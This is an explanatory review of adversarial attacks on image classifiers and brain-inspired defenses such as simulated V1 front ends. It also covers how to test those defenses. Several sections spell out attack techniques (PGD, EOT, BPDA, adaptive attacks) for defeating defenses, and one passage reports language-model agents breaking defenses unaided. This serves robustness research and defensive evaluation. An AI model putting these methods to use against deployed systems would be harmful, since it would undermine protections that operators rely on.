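# Brain-inspired architectures and neural-data regularization as adversarial defenses

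## Small image changes that fool networks, and what is borrowed from biological vision

Brain-inspired adversarial defenses imitate some part of animal vision to make image-recognition networks harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) reproduces a well-known case in which a network recognizes a truck correctly until someone adds faint noise to the pixels, then labels it an ostrich with high confidence. To a person, both pictures show the same truck. Researchers first described such errors in 2013 and have since reduced but not eliminated them. Because people handle these images so well, several groups have built features of biological vision into networks or trained networks on recordings of brain activity.

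### The attack and its budget

A classifier $f$ with weights $\theta$ takes an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

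Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Without a budget, the task would be trivial because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.

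A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so they write attack budgets as fractions with a denominator of 255. A red value of 128 can change to anything from 127 to 129 under a budget of 1/255, from 124 to 132 under 4/255, and from 120 to 136 under 8/255. A change of 8/255 is only about 3 percent of the full range, but the attacker may change every value at once, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Changing them all by 8/255 produces a total change with an L2 length of about 12, and changing them all by 1/255 produces one of about 1.5. By comparison, turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73.

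A robustness figure means little without the attack budget used to measure it. Researchers commonly use a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Work on brain-inspired defenses sometimes uses far smaller budgets. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) tested their networks at L-infinity budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller budget is a quarter of one brightness step, which is finer than an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

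The standard way to search for the worst change is projected gradient descent (PGD). It suits white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore calculate whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

1. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
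3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and the random start has shifted our red value from 128 to 131. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 133, then 135, then 136, because step 3 cuts 137 back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. That inference requires useful gradients, and some defenses spoil the gradients without making the network any safer, which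 is called gradient masking. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense.

Each step of adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the resulting images instead of the clean ones. This approximates $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)]$. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 (its robust accuracy against that attack). With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2 percent on clean images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget under AutoAttack,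 a standard set of four attacks, using a much larger model and 500 million mostly synthetic training images. Adversarial training takes a great deal of computation and usually lowers clean accuracy, but it is the standard against which other defenses are measured.

### From the retina to the inferior temporal cortex

Photoreceptors in the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, turn light into electrical signals. They are dense at the center of gaze and sparser toward the edge, so vision is sharpest at the point a person is looking at. The retina's output cells compare the light in a small spot with the light in a ring around it, so they respond strongly to local contrast and weakly to an even gray. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field in which light can change its response.

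A neuron sends its output as spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly equal size, so the information is in their number and timing. Spikes are noisy, in that a neuron in an awake monkey's visual cortex fires a different train of spikes each time the monkey sees the same picture. Over many repetitions, the variance of the spike count roughly equals its mean.

The optic nerve carries the spikes to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. Neurons there keep the spot-and-ring receptive fields, while signals from the cortex and the brainstem turn their responses up or down. From the LGN the signal reaches the primary visual cortex, or V1, whose neurons respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation, width and position. The usual mathematical model of such a neuron is the Gabor filter, a patch of light and dark stripes that fades out toward its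 borders:

$$g(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u + \varphi)$$

The coordinate $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them; $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, the two sigmas set the size of the patch, and $\varphi$ sets where the light stripe falls. Multiplying the filter by the image point by point and summing the products gives a large number where the image contains a matching edge. Neuroscientists distinguish simple cells, which respond only when the edge is in the right place, from complex cells, which still respond when it shifts slightly. Dapello and colleagues model a simple cell in V1 by setting negative filter outputs to zero, and a complex cell by combining the squared outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.

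After V1 and its neighbor V2, the signal reaches V4, where receptive fields are larger and many neurons respond best to curves, corners and pieces of contour, or to particular colors. The last stage is the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Its neurons respond to complex shapes, faces and whole objects, often regardless of exact position and size, and a weighted sum of their firing rates is enough to tell which object a picture shows. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) loosely compare IT to the layer of an artificial network just before the final classifier.

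Convolutional networks, the family behind most of the defenses here, resemble this pathway a little. As Mumuni and Mumuni note, their convolutions apply small filters across the image much as simple cells do, and their pooling layers discard exact position somewhat as complex cells do. They typically leave out the retina's uneven sampling, the noise, the spikes, and the dense connections that run sideways and backward within the cortex. Brain-inspired defenses draw on these missing features.

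### Why human vision might hold a defense, and where the argument is weak

Perturbations that fool a network barely affect people, so some property of human vision may protect against them, and a network with the same property might be protected too.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to spot perturbed images. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes but noticed larger ones with some regularity. People can also notice a change and still classify the image correctly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made few errors when classifying single adversarial images, even at 16 brightness steps.

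The same group also found that such changes influence people. They showed 389 participants pairs of altered copies of a single photograph, such as one of an omelet, with one copy pushed toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only two brightness steps, participants chose the predicted copy on 52 percent of trials, a tiny but statistically reliable effect compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images responded in line with the perturbation 85.3 percent of the time. Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess which label a machine will give such an image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images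 tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement dropped to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and response options.

At 8/255 on small pictures, the human advantage shrinks further. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy was about 90 percent. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or had drawn a convincing picture of another class. The sample was only three raters, all members of the research team, but a network as robust as a person would probably still not get a perfect score on this benchmark.

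In all of these tests, the experimenters showed people images made to fool a network, which is a more important limitation than the tests' size. Nobody can run PGD on a person, because that would require computing gradients through a brain, so nobody has tested human robustness against the kind of attack that breaks networks.

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex and fitted a network to predict the responses. Over six days, they ran PGD on the network, showed the monkey the resulting images, and refitted the network to the new recordings. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, as the usual argument would predict, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. A change of L2 length 2.5, equivalent to shifting every pixel value by less than two brightness steps, was on average about enough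 to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favorite. The true sensitivity can only be higher, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of the sites. At the smallest perturbation size, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth as the model improved. This is the most serious challenge to the premise that primate vision resists such changes, but it does not settle the matter, because the experiment measured single sites and not what the monkey recognized. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors across a population of neurons or in a later area, or that primate recognition is less robust than is commonly assumed.

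Even if people are as robust as they seem, the feature a network copies from biological vision may not be the one that protects them. Veerabadran and colleagues list four plausible reasons for the gap between people and networks: human experience is richer than any image dataset, human vision serves many goals besides naming objects, people represent scenes as three-dimensional objects, and the cortex is full of recurrent connections. Engineers can copy only the recurrent connections directly from anatomy. Resemblance to the brain can also be a misleading guide to robustness. When Dapello and colleagues removed the simulated neural noise from their V1 model, it predicted recordings from real V1 neurons about as well as before, but the network built on it lost 30.6 percentage points of accuracy under white-box attack.

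Robustness does not require human-like vision, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's answers about half the time, which follows from the design, because exactly one network in each pair could match a given answer. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Adversarial training therefore makes networks more robust but leaves a clear gap between their categories and people's. Whether closing that gap would make networks still more robust is a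 separate question that has to be settled by experiments on the defenses.

### Copying a mechanism or fitting recorded data

There are two ways to borrow from the brain. An engineer can copy a known mechanism, as Dapello and colleagues did when they replaced the first layers of a network with fixed Gabor filters, simple and complex cells, and noise. Or the engineer can leave the architecture alone and train the network to match recorded activity, by adding a second term to the training loss:

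$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{neural}}$$

The neural term is large when the network's internal responses differ from the recordings, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Li and colleagues used this method in 2019 with recordings from mouse V1 and reported better resistance to both noise and white-box attacks on grayscale CIFAR images.

Copying lets researchers remove parts one at a time to see which mattered, but it can only include what neuroscientists have already described. Fitting might transfer useful properties that nobody has yet named, but it makes it hard to tell what caused any gain. Dapello and colleagues raise this objection to the mouse study and add that mice see much less sharply than people or macaques. Recordings are also scarce. The macaque dataset on which Dapello and colleagues scored their own models covers 102 neurons and 450 images. The two routes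 overlap, since the Gabor filters in those models take their sizes and orientations from published measurements of neurons.

### Attacks and ordinary image damage

Papers on these defenses often report robustness to common corruptions as well as to attacks. Common corruptions are non-adversarial damage such as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. These corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular network, so the score measures average-case performance. An attack searches for the worst case within a limit on how much the image can change. A network can therefore do well on thousands of random disturbances and still fail on the one an attacker would choose.

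Dapello and colleagues' figures for four versions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, show how much the two can differ. Each figure is the percentage of ImageNet pictures classified correctly, and the attacks stay within 1/255 or similarly small limits in other norms.

| Network | Clean | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 27.6 |
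| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 42.3 |
| Trained on noise and restyled images | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 | 34.9 |
| Simulated V1 front end | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 |

Adversarial training tripled accuracy under attack but made the network worse on corrupted images. Training on noise and restyled images greatly improved accuracy on corrupted images but barely helped against attacks. The simulated V1 had the highest mean of the two scores, 18 points above the standard network. Nearly all of that gain came from accuracy under attack, which rose 34.7 points, while accuracy on corrupted images rose 1.2. Removing the noise from the V1 model sharply lowered its accuracy under attack but raised its accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5 points.

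## How to test whether a defense holds against an attacker who knows it

A network's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness. When PGD fails on an image, either no change within the budget would fool the network or PGD did not find one that would, and the image counts as correctly classified either way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. They examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were missing, wrong or too noisy to guide an attack. Better attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. The remaining two defenses were forms of adversarial training.

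### An early case: saturated networks

An earlier example comes from a brain-inspired defense. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) argued that parts of a biological neuron's dendrites, the branching fibers that receive its input, behave like switches. They rest far below or far above a threshold, so a small change in the input rarely gets through. Units in artificial networks add up many weighted inputs, and tiny changes to all of them can produce a large change in the sum. Nayebi and Ganguli therefore trained networks to keep their units saturated, meaning in the flat parts of their response curves.

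One of Nayebi and Ganguli's networks used sigmoid units, whose output $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$ rises from 0 to 1 as the input $h$ grows. The slope is $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is largest in the middle and almost zero at both ends. They added the slopes of all the units to the training loss, so training pushed them toward zero. Backpropagation multiplies the attacker's gradient by these same slopes at each layer, so the penalty also removed the signal that an attack follows.

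They tested the networks on MNIST, small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 64/255. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the size of the whole budget. It cut an ordinary sigmoid network's accuracy from 97.6 percent to zero, and the saturated version's from 97.0 to 94.4 percent. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5 percent accuracy, compared with 83.8 percent for one adversarially trained on FGSM images.

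Nayebi and Ganguli also ran an attack with no limit on the size of the change, trying to alter a picture of a 3 until the network called it a 7. It had not succeeded after 30 million steps, which should have raised suspicion. Such a picture must exist, because without a limit the attacker can swap the 3 for a real 7, and the network recognized nearly all real digits. The search failed to find one, which is no evidence that the network was robust.

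Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, retrained two of the three network types with the same penalty and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98 percent of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. Every value was zero for 97.9 percent of the images, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

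To repair the gradient, Brendel and Bethge lowered the units' gain, which sets how steeply a unit responds to its input. If a unit receives an input of 10,000, the computer rounds its output to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0. At a thousandth of the gain, the unit behaves as if its input were 10. Its output is still 0.99995, but its slope is now tiny instead of zero, which is enough because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. They used the low-gain copy of the network only to compute the change to the image, then gave the altered image to the original network. Their other network used ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. In that network, the final step that turns scores into probabilities had saturated, so they scaled down the scores instead. The table gives the percentage of digits each network classified correctly.

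| Network | Clean | FGSM, raw gradients | FGSM, repaired gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98.0 | 2.5 | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

Brendel and Bethge wrote their rebuttal without the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. They also did not test the convolutional network, which had scored best. But they showed that the published evidence was not enough to distinguish a robust network from one with unusable gradients, and it was up to the defenders to prove that their networks were robust.

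Gradients can also vanish or grow out of control when a defense feeds its output back through the same computation many times, which is a risk for networks with feedback. Athalye and colleagues encountered this problem in defenses that use an optimization loop to clean up an image before classifying it. They avoided computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

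### Randomness and steps without a gradient

A network with simulated neural noise gives a slightly different output, and a different gradient, each time it processes the same image. An attacker who relies on one draw of the noise ends up with a change that fits that draw and may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y)$$

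Here $r$ is the network's internal randomness, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are separate draws. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and the noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign about 54 percent of the time, and the average of 100 draws does so about 84 percent of the time. Across 150,000 pixel values, even 54 percent accuracy gives the attack a useful direction, so noise usually weakens an ordinary attack without stopping it. The number of draws an attack needs depends on the defense.

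Other defenses contain a step that has no useful gradient. Take one that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A value of 139 becomes 128, and so do 138 and 140, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD does not move. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the rounding when it runs the network forward, but on the way back it uses a smooth function that behaves similarly. Here the simplest choice is to treat the rounding step $g$ as if it did nothing:

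$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

If this gradient points upward and the step size is 2, three steps raise the value from 139 to 145, and the rounded value jumps from 128 to 160. A change of six brightness levels has shifted the classifier's input by 32. Athalye and colleagues found that attackers must use the smooth function only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass too made attacks far weaker or useless. Spiking networks pose the same problem, since a neuron either fires or does not. Engineers train these networks with smooth stand-ins called surrogate gradients, which attackers can use too.

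BPDA can also help when a gradient exists but is of no use to the attack. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, studied defenses that pass each image through a compression network to remove the attacker's changes. A ResNet-50 behind a compressor called Hyperprior classified 78.7 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly and 78.8 percent under PGD at 4/255, so the protection appeared perfect. Accuracy fell to 10.9 percent when the attack treated the compressor as if it did nothing on the backward pass, and to 1.0 percent when the attack used a substitute network trained to imitate the compressor.

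### Running the test

1. Fix the norm and the budget first. Good accuracy at 1/255 does not imply good accuracy at the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. Measure several budgets, including one large enough to ruin the picture, and use attacks built for the chosen norm.

2. Run PGD against the whole system, including any filtering or resampling of the image, and keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling. With CRDR, a compressor that Räber and colleagues set to fill in realistic detail, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1 percent after 10 steps, 20.8 percent after 100 and 19.2 percent after 400. Restart from several random points as well, and count an image as safe only if every attempt fails. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that restarts can often lower accuracy by 10 percent or more.

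3. If any part of the defense is random, use EOT. Decide too whether the attacker may submit the same image repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues found one randomized defense that misclassified unaltered test images on 5 to 10 percent of tries, so an attacker could simply keep resubmitting a picture.

4. Use BPDA for steps without a useful gradient, and repair saturated units.

5. Add attacks that use no gradients. These query the network with slightly different images and follow the changes in its scores, or only in its final label. Carrying over images that fooled a different network is a poor replacement. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

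6. Work out what the defense depends on, and attack that.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, automates much of this. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. Durgule (2026) notes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that many models with good published results did much worse against AutoAttack. Because it needs no tuning, it makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. However, it cannot do the last step in the list, because its attacks are not tailored to how a particular defense works.

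Tramèr and colleagues took that last step to break a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the network's class scores shifted in a suspicious way. Its inventors had tested it against PGD with EOT and reported that it still caught 71.4 percent of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong answer, and the detector picked up that confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that would give the attacked image the same class scores as an ordinary image of another class. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17 percent of them. When the researchers applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none.

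The same team broke all thirteen defenses it studied, although nearly all of the inventors had tested theirs with adaptive attacks. Some inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The team's successful attacks were simpler than the inventors' and stayed close to plain gradient descent, often targeting only the one or two components the defense depended on. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding a new defense to adversarial training often left a network less robust than adversarial training alone. This happened with k-winners-take-all, which silences all but the strongest units in a layer. A test of any added component should therefore include a control network that is trained the same way and differs only in lacking that component.

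### Warning signs, and why their absence proves little

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking. Hyperprior shows several of them.

- Black-box attacks, which do not use the defense's gradients, do better than white-box ones. At 4/255, changes computed on the classifier alone cut Hyperprior's accuracy to 48.8 percent, while PGD through the full defense left it at 78.8.
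- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker has no budget limit, as in the attempt to turn a 3 into a 7.
- A larger budget barely helps. Hyperprior kept 79.1 percent at 2/255 and 77.8 percent at 16/255.
- One big step works better than many small ones. More generally, extra steps should help until the attack has converged, and with Hyperprior 400 steps did no more damage than 10.
- Random guessing within the budget, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

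Another sign, which postdates the 2018 list, is that a randomized model is more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much. But those versions shorten their steps when the loss stops rising, and random jumps in the loss can make them do so at the wrong time.

Räber and colleagues used another check that takes very little effort. They replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers and repeated the attack at 4/255. Accuracy was 79.2 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for the real gradient, so the real gradient had given the attacker no useful information.

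Any of these signs is good evidence that an attack has failed, but it is unsafe to infer from their absence that the attack worked, as Athalye and colleagues warned when they published the list. Researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add, shows none of the five signs. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them at 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9 to 60.6 percent. With EOT over 25 draws, the noisy network's accuracy was 44.5 percent, so the noise had made it less robust than the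 control. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, noise type and budget that they tried.

The checklist missed this because it tests whether stronger attacks beat weaker ones. Noise had weakened both the one-step attack (FGSM) and the many-step attack (PGD), so PGD still beat FGSM and the defense scored too high against both. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that this will not catch every case.

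A tester can't judge robustness from how smoothly an attack runs. Durgule recorded complete PGD runs against a small network trained on pictures of clothing. Versions with substantially different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions. The study covers one small architecture, but that is enough to show that testers still need to measure accuracy under a strong attack when the loss curve is well behaved.

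### How evaluations still go wrong

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective by early 2025. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites two recent errors that are hard to spot because the methods look standard. In one, defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, passed incorrect gradients to the attack. In the other, certain training settings caused gradient masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, which made it look more robust than it was. Combining a brain-inspired component with adversarial training therefore doesn't rule out masking.

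Stopping an attack too early also inflates robustness scores. Räber and colleagues compare CRDR with rival defenses after ten steps of PGD at 4/255, where CRDR keeps 35.9 percent accuracy and the rivals keep between 28.0 and 42.2 percent. Their own 400-step attack cut CRDR to 19.2 percent, below every rival's ten-step figure. The rivals' figures come from another paper and might also drop under a longer attack, so the ranking is unknown. Räber and colleagues concede that the robustness they had earlier reported for repeated compression came largely from gradient masking, but their new results suggest that some of CRDR's robustness is real. At 4/255, attacks using the true gradient worked much better than those using either BPDA substitute, and 400 steps at 16/255 reduced accuracy to 1.3 percent.

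Tests with fixed attacks can also overstate how well a defense protects privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses that change gradients to try to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. The designers of these defenses tested them with fixed attacks, but simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the private data.

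Outsiders often cannot run the test because they cannot get the defense's code to work. Carlini and colleagues collected 211 varied papers that proposed defenses and came with code. After a few hours on each, they got the code from only 46 to work, and most of the failures were due to outdated libraries and missing instructions. They wanted to test whether language models could break the defenses unaided, a job that Tramèr and colleagues had said nobody could automate. The best agent broke 21 percent of the real implementations and 54 percent of simplified teaching versions. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do now.

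## Building a simulated primary visual cortex into the first layers

Gabor filters are the easiest part of V1 to copy, but on their own they add little protection against attacks. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes networks with Gabor filters in their first layers but no simulated neural noise, and reports gains of up to 9 percent in accuracy under attack. On MNIST digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the filters raised a small network's accuracy from 4.39 to 7.94 percent, so it still misclassified more than nine digits in ten. A year later, Dapello and colleagues published VOneNet, a fuller simulation of V1.

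### From pixels to an ordinary network

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary convolutional network with the VOneBlock, a fixed model of V1. In ResNet-50, the replaced block is a single convolution with its normalization, rectification and pooling.

1. **Draw the filters.** Before training, a program picks 512 Gabor filters at random. Their orientations, stripe widths, sizes and shapes follow the distributions that physiologists have measured in primate V1. The model treats a picture 224 pixels wide as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree, so a filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree repeats its stripes every 14 pixels. Each filter looks at only one of the three color channels. Training never changes these filters.

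2. **Apply them to the image.** Each filter slides across the picture in steps of four pixels, which gives a 56 by 56 grid of responses.

3. **Turn the filter outputs into cell responses.** Half of the 512 channels act as simple cells and half as complex cells. Writing $g_0$ for a filter, $g_{90}$ for the same filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and $*$ for convolution, the responses are, apart from a constant scale:

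$$r_{\text{simple}} = \max(0,\; g_0 * x) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{complex}} = \sqrt{(g_0 * x)^2 + (g_{90} * x)^2}$$

When a striped pattern slides sideways, one of the two squared terms falls as the other rises, so the complex cell's response stays roughly constant while the simple cell's response rises and falls.

4. **Add noise.** The model scales the responses to match the average spike counts of real V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, then adds random noise whose variance equals the scaled response. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula equivalent to this, with the default settings $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.07$:

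$$\tilde r = r + \frac{\sqrt{|a r + b|}}{a}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, so the noise on a typical unit has a standard deviation of about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on during training and use.

5. **Compress the channels.** The next block of ResNet-50 expects 64 channels, so a 1×1 convolution computes 64 weighted sums of the 512 noisy responses at each grid position:

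$$h_k = \sum_{j=1}^{512} w_{kj}\,\tilde r_j, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 64$$

Training sets the weights $w_{kj}$. Each sum combines many units with independent noise, so the network can recover a usable signal even when the individual units are very unreliable.

6. **Train the rest as usual.** The remaining layers are those of ResNet-50, and they learn from ordinary ImageNet pictures. No adversarial examples are involved.

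### What the ImageNet result measured

Dapello and colleagues ran PGD through the whole network, back to the pixels. The noise does not block the gradient, because the program can draw $\eta$ first and treat it as a constant when differentiating. The attack used EOT with ten draws per step. Larger budgets eventually drove accuracy to zero, and extra steps strengthened the attack, so neither check indicated gradient masking.

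Under these attacks, the V1 network was 51.1 percent accurate, nearly matching the 52.3 percent of an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was 9.3 points higher, and it did not need the extra computation of adversarial training. The front end also made AlexNet and CORnet-S more robust.

However, the attacks were small. Each white-box figure is an average over six attacks, a weaker and a stronger one in each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. The largest L-infinity budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. The adversarially trained network was trained to resist changes of 4/255, which lowered its clean accuracy. Its results at 1/255 reflect all of that lost accuracy but leave out much of the robustness it gained.

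The average also obscures a steep drop in accuracy between the two budgets. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, trained a slightly modified VOneNet and reported each attack separately. The network averaged 50.5 percent over the same six attacks, close to the original figure, but its accuracy fell from 62.6 percent at 1/1020 to 30.4 percent at 1/255, which is one brightness step. The front end still helped substantially at 1/255, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.4 percent.

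### Which filters and cells matter

Dapello and colleagues trained further versions of the network, each with one part of the V1 model removed or altered. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete model. The dividing line between coarse and fine stripes is 2 cycles per degree.

| Change to the V1 model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean |
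|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |

Complex cells matter more than simple cells for resisting adversarial attacks, but less for handling corrupted images. Filters that detect fine stripes improve the network's performance on clean and attacked images but worsen it on corrupted ones, particularly those with noise or blur.

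None of these changes lowers accuracy under attack by more than 4.5 points, although the whole front end adds 34.7. Removing the noise lowers accuracy far more than any of them. Dapello and colleagues conclude that all the components contribute. This is fair for the cell types and the fine-striped filters, but not for the exact distribution of filter settings, at least under attack, where the change of +0.4 points has a standard deviation of 0.8 across three training runs.

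The Gabor filters still contribute robustness that arbitrary filters do not. Su and Kempe replaced them with fixed random filters, kept the V1-style noise, and tested the network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy was 0.07 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the Gabor version. When they kept the Gabor filters and removed the noise, accuracy was 0.9 percent, so most of the robustness at this perturbation size required both.

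### The same front end at 8/255

That control was part of a larger re-test, in which Su and Kempe examined how the V1 model would do at the budget most CIFAR-10 studies use and whether a front end designed without monkey data could replace it. They describe the original attacks as one sixteenth of standard strength. This is true of the smaller L-infinity budget (1/1020, against the ImageNet standard of 4/255), but the larger one was a quarter of that standard.

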